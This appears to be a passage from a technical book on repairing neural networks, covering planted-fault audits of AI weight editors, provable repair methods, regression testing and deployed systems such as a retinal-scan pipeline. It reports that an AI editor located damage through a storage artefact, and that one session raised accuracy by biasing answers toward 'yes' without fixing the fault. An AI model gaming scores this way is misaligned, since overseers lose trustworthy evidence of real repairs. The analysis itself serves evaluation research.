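Nobody knows which of Qwen's weights cause the loops, so nobody can check whether an edit corrected those weights. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) avoided this problem by damaging working networks and keeping the original weights for comparison.

He used two models that answer questions about pictures. SmolVLM-256M had to say whether a circle was left of, right of, above or below a square. LFM2-VL-450M answered yes-or-no questions about positions in photographs. Both models consist of a vision encoder, a matrix called the projector and a language model. They do have parts, then, but the parts pass each other long lists of numbers that nobody can read. Aluguvelly planted four kinds of fault:

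- scaling, which multiplied each of a quarter of the projector's rows by a constant, between 0.50 and 2.01 for SmolVLM and between 0.6 and 5.15 for LFM2-VL;
- noise, which added random values to 1% of the weights in one matrix of the vision encoder;
- sign reversal, which turned positive weights negative, and negative ones positive, in some rows of one matrix of the language model;
- swaps, which exchanged rows or columns of the projector.

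His main experiments combined the first three, which together damaged about 1.8 million of SmolVLM's weights, or 0.7%.

Astra did the repairs, starting each session with the damaged weights and sixteen labelled examples. It could request accuracy scores for trial edits, up to 24 in 30 minutes for SmolVLM and up to eight in 15 minutes for LFM2-VL. It could change up to two million weights but could not use gradients. Nobody told it where the faults were, and the prompt said that an edit might be unnecessary. Afterwards Aluguvelly measured accuracy on new images and compared every changed weight with its original value, bit for bit.

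Over six sessions on three damaged copies of SmolVLM, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 83.9%, slightly above the undamaged models' 83.3%. Astra, the AI system making the repairs, changed only damaged weights. It restored all 1,769,472 rescaled weights to exactly their original values and reduced or removed the noise, but missed the reversed signs. Accuracy on colour questions and reworded questions also recovered, so there was no sign of side effects. Judged on accuracy alone, this would be the best evidence in the field that an AI system can diagnose and repair an undivided network.

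The repair depended on an accident of how the weights were stored. The original weights were in a 16-bit format, but Aluguvelly kept and edited them in 32-bit files, where the last 16 bits of every undamaged weight are zero. Scaling and adding noise filled those bits. Similarly, if someone multiplies a few numbers in a list of whole numbers by 1.37, a 12 becomes 16.44 and a 25 becomes 34.25, so the decimals show which numbers have changed. Dividing by 1.37 makes them whole again, and very few other divisors do, so the decimals can also be used to find the correction. Astra noticed the extra bits without prompting and used them both to locate the damaged weights and to work out how to correct them.

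Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits, which in the example leaves 16 and 34. Rounding changed each weight by at most 0.4% and did not change any of the models' answers to the test questions. This time five of the six sessions returned no edit. The sixth changed healthy weights, gaining one answer about position and losing fifteen about colour. Three more sessions with greater reasoning effort gained nothing.

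He refilled the extra bits with random values, on either the damaged weights or healthy ones, to separate the two uses of those bits. The table shows the results for SmolVLM.

| Damaged weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Sessions that edited the damage | Damaged weights restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 38.5% | 83.9% | 6 of 6 | 98.4% |
| Rounded | 38.5% | 38.8% | 0 of 6 | 0.0% |
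| Rounded, random bits on damaged weights | 38.5% | 79.7% | 6 of 6 | 0.0% |
| Rounded, random bits on healthy weights | 38.5% | 56.5% | 4 of 6 | 0.1% |

Most of the recovered accuracy came from knowing where the damage was. Unexpectedly, misleading marks helped (last row of the table). They seem to have led Astra to examine the weights more closely, and in four sessions it found the rescaled rows from their unusual size and gaps in their values. Multiplying whole numbers by 1.4 and rounding leaves similar gaps, because the result is never 2, 5 or 9.

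So the rounded weights still contained usable evidence. When Aluguvelly added a sentence to the prompt that suggested that kind of statistic but named no location, accuracy on six new copies rose by 19.7 points, compared with 0.7 for a placebo sentence. But he already knew the fault when he wrote the hint, and the hint also led Astra to edit all six healthy models it was given. Swapped rows and columns leave no such gaps, and Astra never found them unaided.

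LFM2-VL gave a similar result. Accuracy rose by 17.1 points in sessions with unrounded weights and by 3.6 points in sessions with rounded ones. Four of the six rounded sessions found the rescaled rows, because the largest factors made them stand out, and two of those restored 87% of the rescaled weights exactly, but none found the noise. In one damaged copy, restoring the rows while leaving the noise produced 53 correct answers out of 96, and removing the noise as well produced 73. A good repair can look useless while a second fault remains, as happened with the heating system's sensor and controller.

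### What accuracy would have hidden

Astra could not repair the rounded copies, although they failed the same questions as the unrounded networks. The accuracy gains in the unrounded sessions are therefore not enough to show that Astra could diagnose a broken network. Real faults don't always leave marks in the low bits. For example, a memory error that flips one bit of a 16-bit weight leaves none. A short fixed script that searched for the right divisors recovered 40.6 of the 45.3 points that Astra gained on SmolVLM, which also suggests that the task needed little understanding of the network.

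Accuracy was misleading in other ways too. One session on a rounded copy of LFM2-VL reported finding no defect and instead made the model more likely to answer "yes". This added 12 correct answers out of 96 without changing any damaged weights. In the opposite case, a repair program changed only 128 rescaled rows, and accuracy fell from 52.1% to 13.5%. The model had started to write more text after its answers, and the scoring program marked those responses as wrong. When only the first word was scored, the model had 52 correct answers, compared with 51 before the repair.

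The audit covers two small models and mostly one kind of editor. It also needs the original weights, which are unavailable when a network has learned its fault from data. It is still the most informative repair experiment on an undivided network, because it tests the second and third claims behind local repair rather than inferring them from a score. Those claims are that engineers can trace a fault and that they can correct it without changing anything else.

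### Restoring the faulty part or compensating elsewhere

Interpreting these results requires distinguishing restoration from compensation, which cannot be done from a score. A repair restores the faulty part if that part does its own job correctly again, and compensates for it if the part stays faulty but something else offsets the error.

Suppose a weight of 2 feeds two later weights, 3 and 5, so that an input of 1 gives outputs of 6 and 10. A fault changes the 2 to a 3, and the outputs become 9 and 15. An engineer could repair this by changing the faulty weight back to 2. The engineer could instead lower the first later weight from 3 to 2, which returns its output to 6 but leaves the other at 15. Either repair would pass a test of the first output alone. Lowering the second later weight from 5 to 3⅓ as well would correct the other output, and then no test of the outputs could distinguish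 the two repairs. But the weights would now be co-adapted, like the sensor and controller, and correcting the original fault later would lower the outputs to 4 and 6⅔.

Training tends to compensate for damage rather than undo it. Aluguvelly told a standard training program which matrix of the rounded SmolVLM copies was damaged and let it change the whole matrix. The program gained 36.5 points, almost twice as much as Astra with the same hint. But it changed nearly all of the 7.08 million weights, three quarters of them undamaged, and brought the matrix no closer to the original. Astra's edits removed 84% of the distance to the original on average. Aluguvelly concludes that training is the better choice when accuracy is the only goal. That is fair for a network that nobody will change again, but anyone who expects to make further repairs has reason to prefer a smaller gain that comes from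 correcting the damaged weights.

Another way to repair a network is to find the faulty part and suppress it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights that repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with very strong noise, which cut accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 58.5% to zero. The model measured its matrices and found one whose largest weight was 1,397 times the typical size, while no other matrix had a weight above about 162 times. It then cut off every weight beyond 15 times the typical size in that matrix and 19 others.

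Accuracy on the mathematics problems returned to 33.0%. The new values in the damaged rows were unrelated to the original ones, but the repair was in the right place and worked on tasks that the model had not used to find it. Across six sets of questions about images, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy on the mathematics problems reached 55.0%. The changes to the 19 healthy matrices had lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, a side effect that the model's own tests did not detect. The fault was unusually easy to notice, yet smaller models couldn't repair it.

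Readable interfaces would help distinguish restoration from compensation. Aluguvelly could do this because he had the original weights, but an engineer with the digit network needs only the reader's output. If the reader now outputs 4 for a 4, the repair has restored it, even if its weights differ from the originals. If it still outputs 9 but the sums are correct, something downstream is compensating. In a monolithic network, the engineer would need a copy from before the fault or a reliable account of what the damaged weights are supposed to do. Parameter decomposition aims to provide such an account, though so far only for small models.

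Sometimes a network has no correct earlier state to restore. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) took a network of 253 weights that had learned to steer one tractor and moved it to another, whose steering responded more slowly. The network was undamaged, but its timing did not suit the new tractor, which left the path on 352 of 512 test routes in simulation.

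GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each had one session, with up to 25 simulated trials and no other tools. Astra kept the trained network and adjusted 144 of its weights, which reduced the failures to zero. Claude wrote a new controller by setting 227 weights to zero and replacing the other 25, and it failed once. Oksanen's measure of steering error was 7.8 for Astra's version and 9.4 for Claude's. Training the same network for another 20 million simulated steps reduced it to 2.8.

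The two sessions' repairs were almost equally successful on the tests, and the fact that one session discarded the network is visible only in the weights. Kundu's replication contains similar cases, in which Claude Opus 5.5 corrected failing controllers for two simulated tasks and the edited networks implemented controllers known from textbooks. Rewriting is a sensible way to fix a controller that has a few hundred or a few thousand weights and does a job an engineer could write down, but there is no such textbook version of a language model.

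## Proofs and tests that a repair worked

Without a reference version to compare with, an engineer has to judge a repair by tests or by proof. A test runs the repaired network on chosen inputs, while a proof is a calculation that covers every input in a stated set, including untried ones. The engineer needs different methods to check whether the fault is gone, whether anything else changed, and whether the explanation of the fault was right.

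| Question | Tests | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fault gone? | New examples of the fault | Provable repair, verification |
| Did anything else change? | Regression tests | Contracts and bounds at an interface, renewed proofs of old properties |
| Was the explanation right? | Interventions, comparison with the original weights | Proofs about circuits in small networks |

The answers can differ. In the audit with planted faults, one session raised accuracy without changing a single damaged weight.

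### Contracts at an interface

An interface contract splits a proof at the same place as the network. Let A be a set of inputs, C a property of the interface values and B the requirement on the final output. The contract consists of two statements:

- for every x in A, g(x) has property C;
- for every z with property C, h(z) meets requirement B.

Together they imply that h(g(x)) meets B for every x in A. If an engineer repairs g, only the first statement needs a new proof, because the second doesn't depend on g.

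In the digit network with ten scores per image, C might require that, for a 4 and a 3, the score for 4 lead the first list by at least 0.5 and the score for 3 lead the second by at least 0.5. If the adder provably outputs 7 for all such lists, and the correct sum for every other pair of digits under the same condition, engineers can install any reader that keeps those leads. The contract also exposes harmful co-adaptation, since a heating controller that subtracts 2 degrees from accurate readings would fail its half of the proof.

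Few networks come with a contract, so researchers try to infer one. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that looks for a pattern in one layer's activations that guarantees the required output. An engineer then only has to prove that the inputs in question always produce that pattern, which involves just the layers up to and including that one. The repair program NNrepair uses these patterns as its specification and can fix an intermediate layer. The pattern doesn't have to mean anything to a person, so a network can have a contract without a readable interface. However, an engineer who finds that the contract has been violated may not learn what went wrong.

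The most permissive contract would accept every interface value for which h gives the right answer. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) calls the exact calculation of such sets intractable and approximates them by sampling, with a high-confidence guarantee that the approximation contains few wrong values and covers most of the right ones. This is useful for proposing a contract, but the guarantee covers nearly every z in the contract rather than every z.

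Lee and colleagues report that when a classifier can be decomposed, verifying its components is much more practical than verifying the whole.

### How far a change can travel

A contract protects a stated requirement, but it doesn't ensure that the network's other decisions stay the same. To ensure they do, an engineer needs to know how strongly the second module amplifies a change in its input.

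Suppose the second module changes each output score by at most 3 times any change in its input, and a repair to the first module moves that input by at most 0.02 on inputs outside its target. Each score then moves by at most

3 × 0.02 = 0.06

In the worst case, the top score falls by 0.06 and the runner-up rises by 0.06, which shrinks the gap between them by 0.12. Scores of 0.50 and 0.40 could become 0.44 and 0.46, which reverses the decision, while scores of 0.50 and 0.35 could become 0.44 and 0.41, which leaves it unchanged. No decision with a gap above 0.12 can flip, so the engineer can concentrate the new tests on closer decisions. This is a proof only if the figure of 0.02 holds for every input outside the target. If 0.02 is just the largest change seen on some test images, the conclusion is an estimate.

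In a deep network, the provable factor is usually much larger than 3. The simplest way to calculate it is to multiply the factors of the individual layers. Suppose one layer doubles its first number and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer can double a change, so the calculated factor is 2 × 2 = 4. But the second layer undoes the first, so the true factor is 1. For ten such pairs, the calculated factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. With that factor, the calculation shows only that a change of 0.02 at the interface changes the output by at most about 20,000, which is too loose a limit to be useful.

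Better methods track how the values depend on each other, but some overestimation remains. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) includes a proof that an overestimate introduced at one neuron can grow exponentially on its way to the output. One family of methods bounds each neuron's bent response with straight lines. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of robustness proofs, even the tightest method that treats each neuron separately usually certifies disturbances 1.5 to 5 times smaller than an exact calculation would.

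Engineers also have to express the property mathematically. An aircraft's collision-avoidance network receives distances, angles and speeds, so a rule such as "never turn towards a nearby aircraft" can be written as inequalities. Nobody can write inequalities that describe all images of a handwritten 4. Researchers therefore usually take an image with a known label and require the same answer for all images that differ from it by at most a tiny amount at each pixel. This covers faint noise but not a 4 in another person's handwriting.

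Some social requirements are easier to state. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROF, a method for repairing classifiers that treat people differently because of a sensitive attribute such as sex. PROF bounds what the earlier layers can output as that attribute varies, then adjusts the last layer to give consistent decisions within those bounds. The paper reports that the repair generalised to up to 93.16% of the input space.

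A readable interface can confine the difficulty of specifying correct behavior to one module. In the digit network, an engineer can specify everything the adder should do and prove that it does it. The digit reader's task has no formal definition, so that module still needs testing on real images.

### Repairs that come with a proof

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) turn repair into a problem that a standard solver can solve exactly. This is normally hard because one weight affects both how steeply a neuron's output rises and where the neuron switches on. For example, a neuron that outputs max(0, x − 1) stays off until x reaches 1. Changing the weight on x from 1 to 2 gives max(0, 2x − 1), which rises twice as steeply but also switches on at 0.5. With many neurons, each change can switch others on or off, which makes the search for a repair very slow.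 Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method had repaired only three points in a small aircraft network after a few days.

Their method has four steps.

1. Make two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps its original weights and determines which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output using those on-off decisions. Both start with the same weights, so the output is unchanged.
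2. Choose one layer of the value copy to repair. Because the on-off decisions no longer depend on it, the output changes in direct proportion to any change in that layer's weights.
3. For each faulty input, calculate how much each weight in the layer affects each output score, and write the requirement as linear inequalities. For a misclassified squirrel, they say that the score for "squirrel" must exceed every other score.
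4. Give all the inequalities to a linear-programming solver. It returns the smallest change in weights that satisfies them, or proves that no change to this layer can.

In the paper's example, a network outputs −0.5 for an input of 0.5 and −1 for an input of 1.5. The repaired outputs should lie between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If a, b and c are the changes to three weights in the chosen layer, then

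output for 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a

output for 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The first requirement is met only if a is at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, the second output is −1.9 + 1.5b + c, and 1.5b + c must be at least 1.7. Each unit of b adds 1.5 to the output, while each unit of c adds 1, so the smallest repair uses b = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.13 and c = 0. The new outputs are −0.8 and −0.2.

The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. The output of a ReLU network changes linearly over any stretch of inputs for which the same neurons are on, and the repair doesn't move these stretches because the activation copy never changes. If the outputs at both ends of a straight segment lie within the required range, so do all the outputs between them. The solver therefore needs only the ends, or the corners for a two-dimensional region. The number of corners grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and Sotoudeh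 and Thakur covered lines and flat slices.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier that got only 18.6% of 752 difficult photographs right. Repairing one layer corrected all 752 in under nine minutes. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 points for two fine-tuning runs that also corrected all the difficult ones. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because they report the layer whose repair least reduced accuracy on those same ordinary photographs. For two of the ten layers they tried, the solver proved that no repair existed, which training cannot do. Fine-tuning a single layer and stopping early did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it left at least 72% of the difficult ones wrong.

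In a second experiment, the proof covered every degree of fog between 100 clear digits and their foggy versions. The table gives the change, in percentage points, on other images.

| Method | Foggy digits | Clear digits |
|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, layer 2 | +42.9 | −2.4 |
| Provable repair, layer 3 | +46.0 | −5.9 |
| Fine-tuning, first settings | +37.7 | −31.4 |
| Fine-tuning, second settings | +60.0 | −3.2 |

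With good settings, fine-tuning handled fog much better and did little damage, so a proof does not imply a better repair on average. A proof guarantees the repair only on the specified inputs, though the engineer doesn't have to search for settings. The solver minimises the change in weights, but even a small change can alter many answers on other inputs.

### Extending the proofs to larger networks

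In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) dropped the second copy and changed the original network's weights directly. To cover a region of inputs, their method has to handle every corner of it. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the box of images around it has 2³⁰⁷² corners.

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PREPARED, a method that avoids the corners by writing bounds on the output as formulas in the new weights. For example, if an input lies between 1 and 2 and its weight is w, their product is at most the larger of w and 2w. Two linear inequalities express this without fixing w beforehand. The bounds for one layer are used to compute those for the next, and a solver looks for the smallest change that brings the final bounds within the required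 range. To keep the inequalities linear, the method changes weights only in the first layer it edits, and in later layers changes only the constants added to each neuron's total.

Fu (2024), in *Neural network editing*, describes REASSURE, a repair method that changes the network's behaviour only near the fault and comes with a guarantee that the fault is gone. Tao and Thakur dispute this guarantee, citing earlier work that found the method unsound.

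PREPARED repaired all 423 single-property faults in a set of verification benchmarks, each within 45 seconds. The benchmarks include no data for measuring ordinary accuracy, so the repairs' other effects are unknown. In an experiment on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 17.2 million weights, PREPARED corrected the classification of all 50 foggy images it was given, but accuracy on the 10,000 ordinary test images fell from 79.24% to 75.25%.

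The proof also covered only a tiny region around each foggy image. It allowed each pixel to change by half a brightness step, but the images are stored in whole steps, so the region contains no other image that the format can represent. The repair did generalise to other degrees of fog, and the repaired network classified 189 of 200 such versions correctly, but this result comes only from tests.

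The table lists some of the networks that researchers have repaired with proofs.

| Year | Network | Weights | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,350 | Ten flat slices of the input space |
| 2021 | SqueezeNet | 727,626 | 752 photographs |
| 2024 | Tiny ImageNet classifier | 51.9 million | Tiny disturbances of 50 images |
| 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B, a language model | 1.7 billion | The influence of each word in 200 sentences |

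The last row comes from Tao and Thakur's *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, ProGrad, can handle such a large network because it edits only the last few layers and covers a finite list of inputs. It also constrains how strongly each word influences the answer rather than the answer itself. The increase from 51.9 million to 1.7 billion weights is therefore not progress on the same problem. To constrain answers over whole regions of inputs, Tao and Thakur also applied PREPARED to BERT, a 12-layer language model. The edit raised the number of sentences for which the model was provably robust to very small disturbances from 60 to 66, and lowered accuracy from 84.07% to 83.52%.

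*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) helps explain why progress is slow. Verification means checking whether every input in a set gives a safe output. Repair means finding out whether some change to the weights would make all those outputs safe, so it includes a verification problem. The paper also notes that repair tools search over continuous values and then round the result. Rounding can invalidate a guarantee, so the final proof should use the rounded weights.

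### Reusing an earlier proof

Properties proved for a network's old weights may not hold after a repair, so they have to be proved again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a program that makes it faster to prove them for the new weights.

A verifier first calculates a lower bound on the safety margin for the whole set of inputs. If the bound is zero or above, the property holds. If the bound is negative, the property may be false or the bound may be loose. Unless the verifier finds a counterexample, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, which gives a tighter bound in each case. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

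In a small example, the verifier needed nine calculations: four failed and led to splits, and five proved the final cases. After a small change to the weights, IVAN starts with those five cases and skips the four failed attempts. By also removing splits that had helped little, it needs only three calculations. IVAN reuses the way the old proof was split into cases, but recalculates the bounds for the new weights.

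On average, IVAN was 2.4 times faster than starting again for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for collision-avoidance networks, and the largest speedup was 43 times. The speedup depends on the size of the change. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a related method that can often reuse old results for individual cases after a small change, but must redo more when the weights change a lot.

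Ugare and colleagues point out that a change to ordinary software usually affects a small part of the program, whereas most updates to a network alter weights in one or many layers. A repair confined to one module is more like a change to ordinary software. If the modules have a contract, the proofs for the other modules stay valid without even a shortened check.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) split a proof differently in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. They prove a simplified network correct, then separately prove that the simplification is faithful to the original. If the same simplified network covered the repaired one, an engineer would need to redo only the second part. The researchers describe their work as preliminary, and they designed it to make proofs checkable for larger networks, not to save work after repairs.

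### Counting new mistakes

Most networks are too large for any of these proofs, so engineers use regression tests to look for side effects. They run the original and repaired networks on the same cases and count the answers that changed from right to wrong. Total accuracy can hide these new errors because corrected answers offset them.

Suppose the reader from the digit network is tested on 10,000 digits, 1,000 of each kind, and its only errors are 500 4s that it reads as 9s. Retraining then raises its accuracy from 95% to 99%. A regression test may show that the repair corrected 480 of those errors but that the reader now mistakes 80 of the 9s for 4s, which would leave a user with many 9s in their postcode worse off.

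Sotoudeh and Thakur made such a count for the collision-avoidance network. They tested 5,466 situations where it had broken a safety rule and 5,466 where it had been correct.

| Method | Violations fixed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Provable repair | 5,176 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 5,250 | 650 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the two sets together from 50% to 92.1%, and it fixed slightly more violations than provable repair did. But it made 11.9% of the correct answers wrong. If violations made up only 1% of the situations an aircraft meets, the same rates would lower accuracy from 99% to about 88%. Fine-tuning would improve total accuracy only if violations made up more than about 11% of situations. Test sets with a large share of known faults therefore overstate how well a repair will work in use.

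A repair can also have side effects on one group of inputs or on a quality that the main test doesn't measure. Earlier repair methods had been found to leave networks with uneven accuracy across classes or less resistance to adversarial inputs, which motivated Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair*. Their method, INNER, uses a probe to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the fault, then adjusts only the neurons it identifies as responsible. They report that it repairs backdoors (hidden triggers planted by an attacker), adversarial weaknesses and ordinary mistakes while preserving accuracy, fairness and robustness. Other repair methods also worked better when applied to the neurons INNER had found, which suggests that some of the earlier side effects came from changing the wrong neurons.

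Results for other methods show why regression tests should cover more than the targeted behaviour. *DeepProv* (2025) reports that its repairs raised accuracy on adversarial images by about 55% on average, often with almost no effect on ordinary images. Each repair worked best against the attack it targeted and only partly protected against others. On the Tiny ImageNet classifier, PREPARED lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.7 points, but the share of test images on which the network was both correct and provably robust fell from 20.46% to 16.80%.

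Including many close decisions in a regression test also helps. Lee and colleagues did this when they checked whether a divided classifier still agreed with the original.

### What a run without failures establishes

The car controller that GPT-6 Astra repaired succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. This doesn't show that it never fails. If it fails with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of 1,024 successes in a row is

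(1 − p)¹⁰²⁴

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1024) ≈ 0.0029

A controller with a failure rate above about 0.29%, or one episode in 340, would have had less than a 5% chance of such a run, so the failure rate is below that level at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of successes gives almost the same answer. To show a rate below one in 10,000, an engineer would need about 30,000 successes without a failure.

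In Oksanen's tractor experiment, one repaired controller failed on none of 512 routes and the other failed on one. The same calculation puts the upper limits on their failure rates at about 0.6% and 0.9%, so the test gives no real reason to prefer either controller on reliability.

These limits apply only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, so a thousand successes on one kind of ramp set no limit for a steeper one. The cases also have to be independent. Provable repair spoiled none of the 5,466 correct answers in the aircraft test, which would put the rate of lost answers below 0.055%. But Sotoudeh and Thakur took those points from flat slices of the input space, where neighbouring points often share the same outcome, so the evidence is weaker than 5,466 independent cases would provide. If an engineer keeps adjusting a repair until it passes a test, the calculation no longer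 applies, and the final version needs new cases.

### Testing the explanation

A repair can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Suppose an engineer believes that the digit reader mistakes 4s for 9s because its training data contained few 4s with a closed top. Retraining on more 4s of every kind may remove the fault even if the engineer is wrong. If the explanation is right, the unrepaired reader should do well on open-topped 4s, and drawing a line across the gap should change its answer to 9. The engineer can test this only on the unrepaired network, so it is worth keeping a copy.

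For small networks, researchers can prove parts of an explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to find a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour, with a guarantee that holds over a continuous range of inputs, not just sampled ones. Other guarantees cover what happens when an experimenter replaces activations outside the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. The method depends on the same kind of verifier as the other proofs, and according to the paper, current verification techniques remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

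Some explanations can be changed without changing the answers much. ProGrad edits a network so that the measured influence of each word in selected sentences matches a larger model's. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, the edit raised the share of words that met this requirement in 100 misclassified sentences from 25.45% to 100%. Accuracy on a separate set of sentences went from 60.55% to 60.67%. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use the method to tamper with a network's apparent reasons. An engineer who repairs a network by correcting its explanation therefore can't use that explanation as evidence that the repair worked.

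## Repairs in deployed systems

Researchers mostly repair faults that they planted or selected, in networks they can test as often as they like. Companies and hospitals find faults while the system is in use, may need a correction within days, and publish only what they choose to or what a regulator requires. A report on one such repair can show that it was possible and what it took, but not how often similar repairs fail, because people have less reason to publish failures. It also rarely compares the repair with another method, so it leaves open whether modules were necessary. A report has to identify the part that failed and the part that the engineers changed, and describe the effect on behaviour that wasn't faulty, to support the case for local repair.

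### Retinal scans from another make of machine

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to meeting those conditions, although it reports a clinical study on stored scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London rather than a repair to a system in daily use. The scans are three-dimensional images of the retina made by optical coherence tomography (OCT). One network labels each point in a scan as one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and imaging artefacts. A second network turns this tissue map into one of four referral recommendations, from "urgent" to "observation only".

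Eye doctors marked the tissue in 877 scans, on about three of the 128 slices in each, to train the first network. That network then mapped another 14,884 scans with known correct referrals, and the second network learned from those maps. This is the sequential training used for some concept bottlenecks, so the second network could have adapted to the first one's mistakes.

The system gave the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 new patients. The two best of eight human experts, who saw the same scans, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. Graders who were not among the eight experts had determined the correct referrals from the patients' later records. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from scan to referral, and it was wrong for 5.5% as well. Passing everything through a readable map therefore had no measurable effect on accuracy.

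All of those scans came from Topcon machines. When the team tried scans from a Heidelberg Engineering machine, nearly half of the referrals were wrong. The tissue maps showed that the first network had mistaken the unfamiliar appearance of the scans for extra layers of retina. The system runs five separately trained versions of this network, and they produced very different maps of the same scan. An engineer could see from the maps that the first network had failed, without knowing the right referral.

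The team then labelled tissue in 152 scans from the new machine, added them to the original 877 and retrained the first network. They left the second network unchanged and used no new scans with known referrals. They also ran a smaller trial with a machine made by Zeiss.

| Scanner | Wrong referrals before | New labelled scans | Wrong referrals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg | 46.6% of 116 | 152 | 3.4% of 116 |
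| Zeiss | 16.4% of 61 | 6 | 9.8% of 61 |

The Heidelberg result is a large improvement, although four errors in 116 patients are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 9%. Five retina specialists made between two and four errors on the same patients, with clinical notes and photographs of the eye. The Zeiss improvement amounts to only four scans.

This is good evidence for local repair. The readable intermediate output showed which network had failed, and the other network worked with the retrained one even though the two had never been trained together. Each point on the map carries a single label, which leaves little room for leakage. The evidence on side effects is weaker. Including the old scans in the retraining should have preserved performance on Topcon scans, but the published 5.5% error rate for those scans was measured before the retraining.

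The main results also compare the two designs only on Topcon scans. A network that goes straight from scan to referral can't learn from tissue labels, so its engineers would have had to collect Heidelberg scans with known referrals. The study doesn't show how many they would have needed.

The fault was also easy to locate in this design, because a different scanner changes the image but not the eye, so the correction belonged in the first network. If the system missed a rare disease, either network could be responsible. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that a map with one label per point may omit information that other diagnoses need. They suggest adding more labels or continuous values, which would also give unintended information more ways to pass through the map.

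### What became of the retinal system

DeepMind built the system with Moorfields Eye Hospital and said in 2018 that it could be "easily applied to different types of eye scanners". The company added that the research still had to be turned into a product, pass clinical trials and get regulatory approval. The hospital transferred its agreements to Google Health the following year (Moorfields Eye Hospital, *DeepMind Updates*, 2019).

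The algorithm was "still not in routine use" in February 2025, according to Pearse Keane, the ophthalmologist who led the collaboration. He told Jones (2025), in *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*, that experimental code has to be rewritten and documented before it can become a medical device, and that nobody had settled who would pay for such systems. If a developer claims that its software runs on any OCT machine, regulators will want evidence for every existing one. Retraining one network may take 152 labelled scans, but the developer still has to show regulators that the whole system works with each scanner.

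A later trial tested the system, by then called Octane, on people visiting high-street optometrists in the UK. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* that Octane could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants. It supported scanners from two of the makers that the practices used, and even then 30% of the images had an unsuitable size or format. These are ordinary software problems that a readable tissue map does not solve.

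Octane recommended a referral for 96.4% of the people who needed one, but also for 80% of those who didn't (95% confidence interval about 63% to 92%). Here, the need for referral was judged by clinicians, who could also consider a patient's history and preferences. When Sharma and colleagues instead judged it by Octane's own preset referral rules, every referral Octane recommended was correct. They suggest in *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (2025) that Octane probably did poorly against specialists because it follows fixed rules while they use clinical judgement.

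If they are right, engineers could rewrite the rules without changing either network, an even smaller repair than the one in 2018. This would not fix everything, since Octane also found only 68.1% of the diagnoses the clinicians made.

### From driving pipelines to end-to-end networks

A traditional self-driving system has three stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path for the car. If the car brakes for no visible reason, an engineer can check whether perception reported a pedestrian who wasn't there, prediction estimated that a real pedestrian would step into the road, or planning braked without either. The weakness, as with every narrow interface, is that later stages can use only the information passed to them. Understanding AI explains that programmers of early systems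 decided how to represent each object. If they left out the direction a cyclist is looking, the planner could never use it.

An end-to-end network learns what information to pass between its stages. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy describes the company's driving software as an end-to-end network that uses only cameras, according to the online listing for his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). This is the developer's own description, and it doesn't specify which intermediate outputs Tesla's engineers can inspect.

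Networks trained end to end can still have readable outputs. *Neural Volumetric World Models for Autonomous Driving* describes how researchers add intermediate tasks to make such networks easier to interpret. One common task is to draw a map of the surroundings as seen from above. UniAD combines perception, prediction and planning in one network. For repair, it matters whether the planner receives the map or the map is only a side output.

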